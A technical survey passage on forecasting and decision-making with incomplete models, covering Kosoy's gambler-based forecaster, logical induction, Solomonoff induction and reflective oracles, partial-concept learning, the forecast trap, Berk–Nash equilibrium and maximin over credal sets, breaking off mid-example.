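### Forecasts as market prices

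The proof treats the forecast as a set of prices at which gamblers can bet. In the case of the repetition rule, before each odd-numbered bit, a gambler buys a share that pays 1 if that bit repeats the one before it. The price is p, the forecast probability of a repeat. Because the rule always holds, the gambler gains 1 − p every time. If the forecaster can keep the sum of these gains below some limit, p must approach 1. With a limit of 270, for example, p can be below 0.9 at most 2,700 times.

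The general proof requires a way to set prices so that no gambler's profit grows without limit. For each incomplete model, it also requires a gambler whose profit would grow without limit if the model were true and the forecasts stayed away from it.

A bet can concern any feature of the whole sequence, and it may depend on the forecast. If the forecast is μ and the sequence turns out to be x, a bet β pays

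β(μ, x) − E_μ[β(μ, ·)].

The first term is the gambler's payoff, and the second is the price of the bet, which is the expected payoff under the forecast. Every bet is therefore fair according to the forecast. Bets must change continuously with the forecast, as in defensive forecasting.

For any such bet, there is a forecast at which the gambler cannot profit. To find it, associate each forecast μ with all the measures that put their whole probability on the sequences where the bet at μ pays the most. A fixed-point theorem (an extension of Kakutani's) shows that some μ is one of its own associated measures. At this forecast, the price of the bet equals the most it could pay, so the gambler cannot profit. For a single binary outcome, this means finding where the gambler's stake crosses zero.

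When there are many gamblers, the forecaster treats their combined bets as one bet. Suppose one gambler bets according to the model "each bit has at least a 60% chance of being a one", and buys 2 × (0.6 − p) shares in a one whenever the price p is below 0.6. Another bets according to the model "each bit has at most a 30% chance of being a one", and sells p − 0.3 shares whenever p is above 0.3. At a price of 0.5, the first gambler buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2 shares. The combined bet is zero, so the forecaster announces 50%.

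If the true chance is 70%, the first gambler gains 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.04 per bit on average, and the second loses the same amount. If the second gambler can lose only 5, it typically runs out of money after about 125 bits. The forecast then moves to 60% or above, and the first gambler has no reason to keep buying. The forecast does not have to reach 70%, because any forecast of at least 60% is consistent with the surviving model.

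### Budgets

Keeping the gamblers' combined profit at or below zero would still let one gambler win forever while another lost just as much, so Kosoy also limits each gambler's losses to a budget. Before each bet, the construction checks every possible continuation of the sequence and shrinks the bet if any of them would take the gambler's losses beyond its budget.

But a fixed budget could bankrupt a good gambler whose early losses exceed it. Each gambler therefore plays with every whole-number budget at once, giving weight 1/b³ to the version with budget b. Together, these versions can lose at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64.

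The construction then gives the k-th gambler on the list a weight of 1/k². After weighting, the gamblers' total possible loss is at most (π²/6)², or about 2.7. Since the combined bets never make a profit, one gambler can win only what the others lose. Any gambler's weighted winnings are therefore at most about 2.7, and the k-th gambler's winnings before weighting are at most about 2.7k², which is about 270 for the tenth gambler.

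This result holds on every sequence and for any countable list of gamblers. If a gambler's possible losses are limited, its possible gains are also limited.

### Finding a gambler for each model

The next step is to find bets that profit when the forecast is wrong about a given model. For example, suppose each of three values has a probability of at least 0.1 in the model, but the forecast gives them 0.04, 0.50 and 0.46. A share in the first value costs 0.04. Every measure in the model gives that value a probability of at least 0.1, so the expected gain is at least 0.06, whichever one is true.

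Such a bet exists whenever the forecast lies outside the updated set. In a plane, we can draw a straight line between a convex region and a point some distance outside it. The Hahn–Banach theorem extends this result to infinite-dimensional spaces such as the space of measures over sequences. The line corresponds to a function whose expected value is higher under every measure in the set than under the forecast, and the gambler bets on that function.

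This step requires convexity. Suppose a set contained only "always heads" and "always tails", and the forecast gave each a probability of one half. A bet on either side would lose if the coin always landed on the other, so no single bet would have a positive expected gain in both cases.

The gambler's bets must also vary continuously with the forecast, because the fixed-point theorem requires it. Kosoy therefore gives the gambler a tolerance ε. The gambler bets nothing when the forecast's distance r from the updated set is at most ε. When r is larger, the size of the bet is at most r − ε, and its expected gain is at least ½(r − ε)r under every measure in the set. The bet therefore shrinks continuously to zero as r falls to ε, and its expected gain is always at least ε/2 times its size.

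### Why the forecasts must converge

A gambler with a positive expected gain can still have too many open bets, because the limit on profits applies only to gamblers whose worst-case losses are bounded. If every day it buys a share in an event a year away, it will eventually hold about 365 open shares at a time, and in the worst case they could all lose.

Kosoy's gambler therefore places a new bet only when the best and worst possible outcomes of all its earlier bets differ by at most 1. Each bet depends very little on the distant future, so observations gradually settle it, and the gambler always gets to bet again.

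The rest of the argument follows the gambler's total winnings when the true measure μ is in the model:

1. Each bet has an expected gain of at least some fixed fraction α of its size. Group the bets into blocks whose sizes add up to about 1. After k blocks, the expected winnings are at least αk.
2. Luck can reduce the winnings, but a standard inequality for martingales shows that the chance of falling short by more than k^(3/4) is at most about exp(−√k/18). With probability one, this happens only finitely many times.
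3. Since αk eventually exceeds k^(3/4) by any amount, the gambler's losses are bounded with probability one. If the sizes of its bets added up to infinity, its winnings would be infinite too.
4. The forecaster sets its prices so that a gambler with bounded losses also has bounded winnings. The sizes of the bets must therefore add up to a finite total.
5. The amount at stake in open bets then dies out, so the gambler eventually stops having to wait. From then on, it bets whenever the forecast is more than ε from the model. Its expected gains must shrink to zero, which is possible only if the distance falls to ε or less in the limit.

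The construction brings the distance to zero by using a separate gambler for each model and each tolerance 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The list of models is countable, so there are only countably many gamblers, and one forecaster can handle them all.

### Logical induction

Kosoy adapted this method from a theory about mathematical uncertainty. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) asked how a reasoner should assign probabilities to statements that it could settle by computing for long enough, such as the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about this claim. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so it must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2.

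"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner that sets a price each day for shares in mathematical statements. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A slow process of deduction publishes a growing list of theorems. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not, where "possible" means consistent, by simple logic, with the theorems published so far. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that sets prices so that no trader computing its strategy in polynomial time can exploit the market.

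Traders can make money in such a market even from statements that nobody ever proves or disproves. Suppose the theorems show that at least one of two statements is true, but neither is provable alone. A trader buys ten shares in the first at 20 cents and ten in the second at 30 cents. The shares cost $5, and together they are worth at least $10 in every remaining possibility. A logical inductor's prices must therefore come to reflect the logical relations between statements, as well as the truth of provable ones.

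A logical inductor can also learn patterns before deduction confirms them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input, the claim that the output is one of these numbers is easy to write down but slow to prove. A trader could buy a share whenever the price of the latest claim was too low, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and start again. To prevent unlimited profits, the prices of new claims must approach $1 long before the proofs arrive. The trader's strategy is much like the repetition gambler's, and it also requires waiting for earlier bets to settle.

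If no efficient method can detect a pattern in the digits of π, a logical inductor's probability that a late digit is a 7 approaches 10%. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, the shorter version that Kosoy builds on, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties that other researchers have wanted from such a reasoner. They designed logical inductors to have only two of these, that a computer can calculate the probabilities and that efficient traders cannot exploit them, and the other ten follow from those two.

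Garrabrant and colleagues require trading strategies to be continuous for the same reason that defensive forecasting does. If strategies could be discontinuous, a trader could exploit any price for a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents.

Unlike Kosoy's theorem, the original paper gives an explicit algorithm. On day n, it searches by brute force through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the combined trades can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, which keeps the total gain over all days below $1. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, with poor bounds on how quickly it learns.

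Kosoy replaced mathematical statements with events in a sequence of observations, and replaced published theorems with the observations. The observations can be random, so a good gambler may lose some of its bets. The prices must form a probability measure after every observation, whereas a logical inductor's prices become fully consistent only in the limit. The gamblers come from a chosen list of incomplete models instead of from all efficient programs.

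### Speed, computation and the choice of distance

Kosoy's theorem does not give a rate of convergence. For the repetition rule, the gambler's steady gains give a simple bound, but it can be a weak one. The tenth gambler's profit limit of about 270 allows up to 2,700 odd-numbered bits with a forecast below 0.9. A sleeping expert with a prior weight of 1/100, the same as the tenth gambler's weight, allows at most 43. The expert in effect reinvests its winnings, so its influence grows much faster. (Kusum later proved a bound on the total error for models that put computable limits on the probability of the next bit, using a different forecaster.)

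The theorem also doesn't provide an algorithm. A mixture forecaster is easy to run if it has a modest number of hypotheses and each one is easy to run. But Kosoy's forecaster has to find a fixed point after every observation, and *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers* notes that this is often as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even for a modest number of simple gamblers.

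The same note suggests a possible way around this for incomplete models. Each model gets a convex penalty that rises with the forecast's distance from it, so every local minimum of the total penalty is a global minimum. Each gambler then bets in the direction that would reduce its model's penalty fastest. The forecast with the lowest total penalty makes the combined bet impossible to win, and finding it is usually tractable.

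This works in the earlier example of two opposing gamblers. The penalty for the "at least 60%" model is (0.6 − p)² when p is below 0.6, and the penalty for the "at most 30%" model is ½(p − 0.3)² when p is above 0.3. Their sum is lowest at p = 0.5, the price at which the two gamblers' bets canceled. For whole sequences, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance has sharp corners where the direction of fastest improvement is undefined, so the method would need a smoothed version of the distance or a broader definition of a bet. The note is an informal proposal and does not work out these details.

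Before constructing the forecaster, someone has to decide how far ahead its forecasts should be reliable and how quickly that distance should grow. A different choice generally requires a different forecaster. If there is more than one way to update the models, the forecaster may also depend on which one is chosen. However, a single forecaster is enough if each model has a smallest valid updated set.

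## Can a mixture of complete models learn a partial rule, and how fast?

Kosoy's theorem gives no rate of convergence, and its forecaster has to solve for market prices after every observation. A mixture forecaster is simpler, and the dominance inequality could bound how often it goes wrong. But every hypothesis in a mixture has to forecast the bits that a partial rule leaves open. In the earlier example of repeated bits, a model that included the rule lost almost all its weight because it forecast the open bits badly. A much larger class might avoid this, since some of its members could combine the rule with good forecasts of the open bits. The natural candidate is the class of everything a computer program can describe.

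### Solomonoff induction

*Solomonoff induction* is a mixture over all programs. Suppose coin flips choose the bits of a program, and a computer runs it and prints bits, possibly forever. Solomonoff's predictor gives a string the probability that the output begins with that string. A 20-bit program has weight 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, and shorter programs have more weight. If the data come from a computable probability measure, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

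Suppose that the second bit of each pair still repeats the first, but the first bits follow no computable pattern. The source is then not in the class, so this guarantee does not apply. Marcus Hutter asked whether the predictor still learns to forecast the second bits, a question that Kosoy cites as "open problem 4j". Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane answered it in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), after experts had tried for six years. They motivate the question with classification. A program that reads handwriting sees an image, predicts which character it shows, and then learns the answer. A simple rule may map images to characters even if no simple rule generates the images.

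### A sequence that defeats the ordinary predictor

The answer depends on a technical detail. Some programs print a few bits and then halt, or run forever without printing another. The predictor's probabilities for a 0 and a 1 therefore add up to less than one, and the remainder is its probability that the sequence has ended. Lattimore and colleagues use this gap to construct a sequence on which the predictor fails:

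1. Choose a number n, such as 100, and start with an empty string. Run all programs in parallel to get a rising estimate of the probability of each continuation.
2. Whenever the estimate for some next bit exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, append the opposite bit.
3. Each step discards at least 2⁻ⁿ of the total probability, so the string eventually stops growing. Each of its two continuations then has a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ.
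4. A short program can carry out these steps, because it needs to know only n. It prints the string and then nothing more. For n = 100, the string therefore has a probability of at least about 2⁻¹³, up to a constant factor.

After seeing this string, the predictor assigns a total probability of only about 2⁻⁸⁶, again up to a constant, to the next bit being 0 or 1, and almost all the remaining probability to the sequence ending there. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together, with n growing fast enough that this happens infinitely often, and then write every bit twice. The resulting sequence obeys the repetition rule, but the predictor's probability for the correct second bit does not converge to 1.

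The failure is mild, because the probability of the correct second bit stays above some positive constant and the probability of the wrong one goes to zero. So someone who always guessed the more probable bit would eventually stop making mistakes on the second bits.

Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to one fixes the problem. If the predictor gives 0.3 to the correct bit, 0.001 to the wrong bit and the rest to the sequence ending, the normalized forecast for the correct bit is 99.7%. Lattimore and colleagues prove that the normalized predictor learns every rule that can be written as a program that reads the history, always halts, and either predicts the next bit or declines to. If the program's predictions are always correct on a sequence and it makes infinitely many of them, the normalized probability of the predicted bits converges to 1, whatever the other bits are.

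The proof compares the probability of printing exactly a given string and halting with the probability of printing it as the beginning of something longer. If a program's output breaks the rule, we can find the first wrong bit and cut the output off there, which gives a program that prints a finite string and halts. The probability of the wrong continuation is therefore about the same as the probability of printing exactly that string and halting. Changing the string's last bit to the correct one alters this second probability by at most a constant factor. But on any infinite sequence, the probability of printing exactly the first n bits becomes negligible compared with the probability of printing them as a beginning as n grows. The wrong bit's share of the probability therefore goes to zero.

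This argument doesn't show how fast the mixture learns. It also doesn't cover rules that make probabilistic predictions, because no single bit can contradict a rule that gives a 1 an 80% chance. Lattimore and colleagues left both questions open, along with the question of rules whose programs may run forever instead of declining to predict. For example, suppose each bit records whether a certain program halts. A rule could run that program and predict a 1 if it halts, but if it doesn't, the rule would keep running and never decline.

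### Letting hypotheses consult the predictor

A different argument would give a rate. Consider a hypothesis that copies the predictor's own forecast for the first bit of each pair and assigns probability 1 to the second bit repeating the first. On any sequence that follows the rule, this hypothesis has the same log loss as the predictor on the first bits and zero loss on the second bits. If the hypothesis had weight w in the mixture, the predictor's total log loss on the second bits would therefore be at most ln(1/w).

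Sleeping experts work the same way, because an expert that makes no forecast in a round in effect copies the forecaster. But programs can only approximate the forecasts of Solomonoff's predictor, so its hypothesis class need not contain a hypothesis that copies them. Including one requires hypotheses that can use the forecasts of the predictor built from them.

Such self-reference can lead to contradictions. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs, they cannot both predict each other correctly and respond optimally. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids the contradiction with randomness. A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability above p?", where the program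 may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability equals p.

The hardest case is a program that queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 half of the time. That probability equals the threshold in the query, so the oracle may answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can handle all such queries. When programs use it to choose their best moves in a game, they play a Nash equilibrium.

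Kusum applies this to forecasting, using a class that Wyeth and colleagues constructed. The hypotheses are all programs that can flip coins and consult one fixed reflective oracle. If a program might fail to produce a next bit, the oracle's answers determine how to divide the missing probability between 0 and 1, so no hypothesis predicts that the sequence will end. The mixture predictor for this class is also in the class, so a hypothesis can look up the predictor's forecasts, change some of them and keep the rest.

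This is consistent with the earlier proof that no forecaster a computer can run has its own contrary sequence among its hypotheses. The class contains a program that asks the oracle for the less likely bit and outputs it, but when the forecast is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random, which makes the program's output random too. At any other forecast, the program gives its output probability 1, and the predictor's loss exceeds the program's by more than ln 2. If the program has a weight of one in a million, the dominance inequality implies that such forecasts occur at most about 20 times on average. The predictor therefore forecasts exactly one half almost all the time on data from this program.

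### How many violations?

Kusum's main theorem covers any incomplete model that gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next bit is a 1. The bounds may depend on the history, but a program must be able to compute them. Write dₜ for the distance from the forecast at time t to the permitted interval, which is zero if the forecast is inside it. For every source that satisfies the model,

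2 · E[ d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + … ] ≤ (K + C) ln 2.

K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes both bounds. C is a constant that depends on the predictor and the programming language, but not on the model. The sum runs over the whole infinite sequence, so the distance must go to zero with probability one. The source need not be computable, and an adversary may make any choice the bounds allow.

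If K + C is 100 bits, the right-hand side is 69.3, so the expected sum of squared distances is at most 34.7. Each violation larger than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of such violations is at most about 3,466. For violations larger than 0.01, the bound is about 347,000. The theorem does not determine when the violations happen, and C is hard to know in practice.

The proof compares the predictor with a *clipped* version of itself:

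1. Move each forecast to the nearest point of the permitted interval. If the interval is 60% to 80% and the forecast is 50%, the clipped forecast is 60%. Forecasts already inside the interval stay the same.
2. A program can produce the clipped forecasts from the predictor's forecasts and the two bounds. They therefore form a hypothesis in the class, with a weight of at least 2 to the power −(K + C).
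3. By the dominance inequality, the predictor's total log loss exceeds the clipped version's by at most (K + C) ln 2 on every sequence.
4. The true probability is inside the interval, so clipping moves the forecast toward it. The expected saving is at least the KL divergence between the clipped and the original forecast. If the true probability is 70%, for example, moving from 50% to 60% saves 0.061, and the divergence is 0.0201.
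5. *Pinsker's inequality* says that this divergence is at least twice the squared distance between the two forecasts, which is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 in the example. Adding up over all times gives the theorem.

For a rule that predicts some bits with certainty, step 3 gives a stronger result. The clipped version has no loss on the predicted bits and the same loss as the predictor on the others. With K + C at 100 bits, the predictor's total loss on the predicted bits is therefore at most 69.3 on every sequence that obeys the rule. Each forecast that gives the correct bit less than 90% adds at least 0.105 to that total, so there can be at most 657 such forecasts. Lattimore and colleagues suggested that a bound of this kind, in terms of the length of the rule, might hold for the normalized version of Solomonoff's predictor, but whether it does is still open.

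The theorem also covers probabilistic rules, for which the lower and upper bounds are equal whenever the rule makes a prediction. If a rule gives the correct probability of each label after every image, the forecasts of the labels converge to those probabilities, even if the images follow no pattern.

Kusum extends the bound to events that depend on the next m bits. The right-hand side becomes m(K + log₂ m + C) ln 2, where the logarithm is rounded up and K now includes a description of the event. For m = 10 and K + C = 100, the limit on the number of violations above 0.1 rises to about 36,000. The factor of m comes from splitting the forecasts into m groups so that no two forecasts in a group cover overlapping periods. Even with this extension, Kosoy's theorem covers many more kinds of incomplete model.

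### Calibration on every sequence

Changing the comparison hypothesis gives other guarantees. Suppose the predictor often forecasts a 30% chance of a 1, but ones appear 40% of those times. A hypothesis that assigns 32.1% whenever the predictor assigns 30%, and otherwise copies it, would have a lower log loss on those forecasts, by about 0.0088 on average. If this hypothesis has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, its total log loss can never be more than 69.3 below the predictor's, so the discrepancy cannot last for more than about 7,900 such forecasts.

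Kusum uses hypotheses like this to prove a calibration result that holds on every sequence. Each forecast in a chosen range, such as 25% to 35%, gets a weight that falls continuously to zero at the ends of the range. If the total weight grows without limit, the difference between the weighted average forecast and the weighted frequency of ones goes to zero. This is calibration with continuous tests, as in defensive forecasting, with the comparison hypotheses in the role of the gamblers. Because the tests are continuous, the result does not contradict Oakes's proof that no prior is calibrated in the ordinary sense on every sequence.

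### The price

No computer can run Kusum's predictor, because it needs a reflective oracle. But some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and with one of those, a program can converge to the predictor's forecasts. Wyeth and colleagues note that other reflective oracles are not limit-computable. A program can also converge to the forecasts of Solomonoff's predictor.

Wyeth and colleagues also note that modeling games with reflective oracles requires all players to share the same oracle, an assumption they find hard to justify. Kusum's theorem avoids this problem because only the predictor and its hypotheses share an oracle, while the source can be any process that satisfies the bounds.

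The clipping argument does not need an oracle if there are finitely many rules and each is easy to compute. The forecaster gives each rule a weight and chooses a forecast p that equals the weighted average of its clipped versions. As in defensive forecasting, continuity guarantees that such a p exists, and a computer can find it quickly. With equal weights on "at least 60%" and "at most 30%", for example, p is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.45. After each bit, Bayes' rule updates the weights as if each clipped forecast were that rule's forecast.

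This forecaster is exactly a mixture of its clipped versions, so the same proof applies, with ln N in place of (K + C) ln 2 for N equally weighted rules. One of the rules should be a fair coin, so that no forecast is exactly 0 or 1. With 16 rules, the expected number of violations above 0.1 is at most 139 for any rule that the source satisfies. Covering every computable rule at once requires the oracle.

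### Hypotheses that leave labels open

Incomplete models also arise in supervised learning, where a learner predicts labels for examples. Kosoy and Pathak mention hypotheses that give some examples no label and hypotheses that allow several labels for the same example.

*A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies the first kind. A *partial concept* assigns yes or no to some examples and is undefined on the rest, and the data come only from examples where the true concept is defined. For instance, a partial concept can express that photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images, without labeling images that never occur.

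A class of ordinary yes-or-no concepts is learnable from independent examples exactly when its *VC dimension* is finite. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples on which the class can produce every combination of answers. Alon and colleagues prove that the same is true of partial concepts, but the usual learning method, which picks whichever concept in the class makes the fewest errors on the data, fails. Suppose there are n possible examples, and each concept answers "no" on half of them and is undefined on the others. A learner that always answers "no" is never wrong. But a learner that must return a concept from the class has to work out where the true concept is defined, which takes a number of examples proportional to n.

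Alon and colleagues show that filling in the undefined answers can make an easy problem impossible. They construct a partial class with a VC dimension of 1, which can be learned from few examples, but every class of complete concepts that extends it has infinite VC dimension and is therefore unlearnable. Their general learning method works out the label of each new example from the whole set of training data, without filling in the undefined answers in advance.

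The other kind of hypothesis gives a set of acceptable labels, and the learner has to produce one of them. For example, a theorem may have many valid proofs. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) measure regret against the hypothesis whose sets most often match the true sets exactly, and find that it depends heavily on the feedback. With finitely many labels, regret over T rounds grows no faster than about √T if the learner sees one acceptable label and also finds out whether its own answer was acceptable. If the learner sees the whole set, regret stays below a constant for some hypothesis classes. If it sees only one acceptable label, regret can grow in proportion to T, even with three hypotheses.

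*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the argument for this last case to a single question with three possible answers. The three hypotheses are that the acceptable answers are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Suppose that answers 2 and 3 are both acceptable two thirds of the time, and only answer 1 is acceptable the rest of the time. The third hypothesis is then wrong a third of the time. If the learner sees one acceptable answer per round, it may see each of the three equally often, and it would see the same thing if answer 2 or answer 3 were in answer 1's place. The learner must give at least one of the answers at least a third of the time. If that answer is the one in answer 1's place, the learner's error rate is at least 4/9, compared with 1/3 for the best hypothesis.

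Seeing only one acceptable answer per question can make learning much harder, even when one of the hypotheses is true. In another of Hanneke and colleagues' examples, all but one of the hypotheses allow answer 1 to every question, plus either 2 or 3, depending on the question. The remaining hypothesis allows 2 and 3 for every question but never 1. A learner that sees all the acceptable answers to a single question can tell which kind of hypothesis is true, and can then give the same answer every time. But if it sees only one answer per question, and that answer is never 1, it cannot tell whether 1 is acceptable. The only safe choice is then whichever of 2 and 3 both kinds of hypothesis allow, and the learner cannot work out which that is from past questions.

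Hanneke and colleagues show that this is the obstacle in general. If each set contains at most ℓ labels, a class is learnable from single answers exactly when the overlaps of up to ℓ + 1 of its hypotheses are learnable from complete sets. Learning from single answers can also be much slower. With ℓ = 2, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% takes roughly ten times as many examples if the learner sees complete sets, but can take a hundred times as many if it sees only one answer per example.

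## How should an agent decide when its model is incomplete?

Unlike a forecaster, an agent has to choose actions as well as predict, and a model that predicts better can lead it to choose worse actions.

### The forecast trap

*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) uses simulated fisheries to show that a model that forecasts more accurately can lead to worse decisions. In one simulation, a manager sets fixed levels of fishing for striped bass and river herring while trying to protect cormorants, which eat herring. The simulated ecosystem has five species, but both of the manager's models treat the three kinds of herring as one. Model A accurately forecasts the bass and cormorant populations, including their steady decline under the policy based on it, but that policy achieves only 38% of the best possible result. Model B overestimates bass and underestimates cormorants, yet the policy based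 on it is almost optimal.

A simpler simulation makes the cause easier to see. Here the manager decides each year how much to catch from a single stock of fish, and wants the largest long-run catch. An earlier manuscript, *The Forecast Trap* (2021), lists the equations. Without random variation, a stock of size Y grows each year as follows:

| | Yearly growth | Growth at Y = 5 | Growth at Y = 8 | Growth is fastest at |
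|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.002 Y⁴ (1 − Y/10) | 0.6 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Model 1 | 2Y (1 − Y/16) | 6.9 | 8.0 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 0.5Y (1 − Y/10) | 1.25 | 0.8 | 5 |

The best policy is roughly to keep the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch each year's growth. Model 1 greatly overestimates growth but has its peak at the right stock size, so a manager who trusts it keeps the stock at 8 and catches about 1.6 a year. Model 2 is much more accurate at stock sizes of both 5 and 8, but a manager who trusts it fishes the stock down to 5 and catches about 0.6 a year.

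In Boettiger's fishery example, learning made the manager's decisions worse. The manager started with 99% confidence in model 1, and a single round of updating moved nearly all the weight to model 2. Compared with using model 1 throughout, updating lowered the total value of the catch by 58%. With 42 candidate models, the loss was 32%. The manager had little reason to suspect a problem, since the low stocks and poor catches were about what the favored model predicted.

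This can happen only if the true process is missing from the candidate models and some other model has the same best policy. Boettiger's examples do not show how common it is in practice. A manager could respond by adding more models or by experimenting. If the manager fished less for a few years and let the stock reach 8, the stock would grow twice as fast as model 2 predicts. A manager could also use a simple rule instead of forecasts, such as raising the catch slightly whenever the stock has grown and lowering it otherwise.

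### Where wrong models lead

When the data source is fixed, a Bayesian's weight generally ends up on the models closest to it. But when an agent's actions change the data, the closest model depends on what the agent does, which depends on what it believes. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe when actions and beliefs are consistent with each other. In a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is optimal given their beliefs, and those beliefs include only the models with the smallest KL divergence from the data that the strategies produce.

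In one example, an instructor praises or criticizes a student after the first of two performances. The two performances are independent, and the feedback has no effect. But the instructor assumes that the second performance will equal the first, plus some effect of the feedback and random noise. Suppose the instructor criticizes every below-average performance and praises the rest. The criticized students then improve by 0.8 standard deviations on average, and the praised students get worse by the same amount, because extreme performances are usually followed by more ordinary ones. The instructor's model fits these data best if criticism helps and praise harms. The instructor therefore begins to criticize some good performances too, and in equilibrium only a dislike of giving insincere feedback limits how many.

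Sometimes no single action is an equilibrium. Suppose a seller can charge 2 or 10, and average sales are 42 − 4 × price, which is 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller assumes that average sales are a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. After a long time at a price of 2, the best-fitting model is a = 40 and b = 3. It predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100 instead of 68, so the seller raises the price. But a price of 10 brings in only 20, and every model that fits this result predicts at least 53 from the low price, so the seller lowers it again. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. The best-fitting model then predicts revenue of 66.7 at either price.

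Esponda and Pouzo proved that every game of the kind they study has an equilibrium, and that if the players' behavior settles down, it settles on an equilibrium. Some of these equilibria are harmless. Under a progressive income tax, for example, the tax rate on a worker's next dollar is higher than the average rate. A worker who thinks the tax is a fixed share of income learns the average rate and works too much. But if the worker thinks the tax rises in a straight line with income and need not start at zero, they learn the correct rate on the next dollar and work the right amount. This second model is also wrong, but like model 1 in the fishery, it is right about the feature that matters for the decision.

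### Choosing with a credal set

An agent that knows its models are incomplete can use a credal set instead of a single distribution. Each option then has a range of expected values, and the agent needs a rule for comparing ranges. The best-known rules are:

- *Maximin* chooses the option whose lowest expected value over the set is highest.
- *E-admissibility*, a rule due to Isaac Levi, permits an option if it has the highest expected value under at least one distribution in the set.
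- *Maximality* permits an option unless some other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

Suppose the chance of an event H is somewhere between 30% and 70%, and the agent must choose one of three options:

| Option | Expected value | Maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if H happens | 0.3 to 0.7 | Rejects | Permits | Permits |
| 1 if H does not happen | 0.3 to 0.7 | Rejects | Permits | Permits |
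| 0.4 for certain | 0.4 | Chooses | Rejects | Permits |

E-admissibility rules out the certain 0.4 because, whatever the chance of H, one of the two bets is worth at least 0.5, but maximality allows it because neither bet alone beats it under every distribution.

Randomizing changes the answer. If the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which bet to take, it has an even chance of winning whatever the probability of H. The coin toss is therefore worth 0.5, so maximin now chooses it, and maximality rejects the certain 0.4.

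Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived maximin from assumptions about preferences. Standard expected-utility theory assumes that if someone prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option never reverses the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when the third option has a guaranteed payoff, because mixing with an uncertain option can provide a hedge, as when the coin toss combines a bet on H with a bet against it. They also assume that people never dislike hedging. Anyone who meets these and a few other standard conditions chooses as if by maximin over a convex set of distributions, and their preferences determine the set.

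### Betting against a predictor

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues for maximin using a bet between Bob, a Bayesian, and an opponent called Omega. Omega asks Bob one of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, and Bob can answer or decline. For each question, "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. A correct answer wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1. Omega is good at predicting both the correct answers and what Bob would say.

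Bob thinks he has an even chance of being right, so he values the bet at 0.05 and accepts. But whenever there is a question he would get wrong, Omega asks that one. Bob therefore wins only if he would have been right on both, which has a probability of 1/4. His expected payoff is

¼ × 1.1 − ¾ × 1 = −0.475.

Over 100 rounds with new questions each time, he loses 47.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.

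Bob cannot solve this problem by learning while he assumes that Omega's choice does not depend on his answers. Once he has heard the question, he must give either "yes" or "no" at least an even chance, so one of them always looks profitable. If he switches to that answer, Omega switches questions. He could escape by including a hypothesis that Omega's choice depends on what he is going to say. Gelb considers this an odd causal assumption. It is true in this game, but Bob would have had to think of it beforehand.

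Ingrid, who uses maximin, does not need a model of Omega. Her credal set leaves open how Omega chooses the question. For any pair of answers she might give, the set includes a distribution under which Omega asks, whenever possible, a question she gets wrong, so answering has a worst-case value of −0.475. Declining is worth 0, so she declines.

Her refusal depends on Omega's ability to predict her. If she could use a coin toss that Omega cannot foresee to choose her answer, she would have an even chance of being right on either question. Her worst-case value would then be 0.05, so she would play under maximin. Randomizing protects a forecaster from Dawid's adversary in the same way.

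### Keeping to a plan

As observations arrive, the agent has to update its credal set. It can end up abandoning a good plan if it uses the obvious method, which is to condition each member separately and then apply maximin to the results. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) gives an example, which appears here with one reward changed. An agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It may be in either of two environments, Copy and Reverse, and has no probabilities for them.

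| Coin | Agent's answer | Reward in Copy | Reward in Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | "tails" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tails | "heads" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Heads | "tails" | 0 | 1 |
| Heads | "heads" | 1 | 0.1 |

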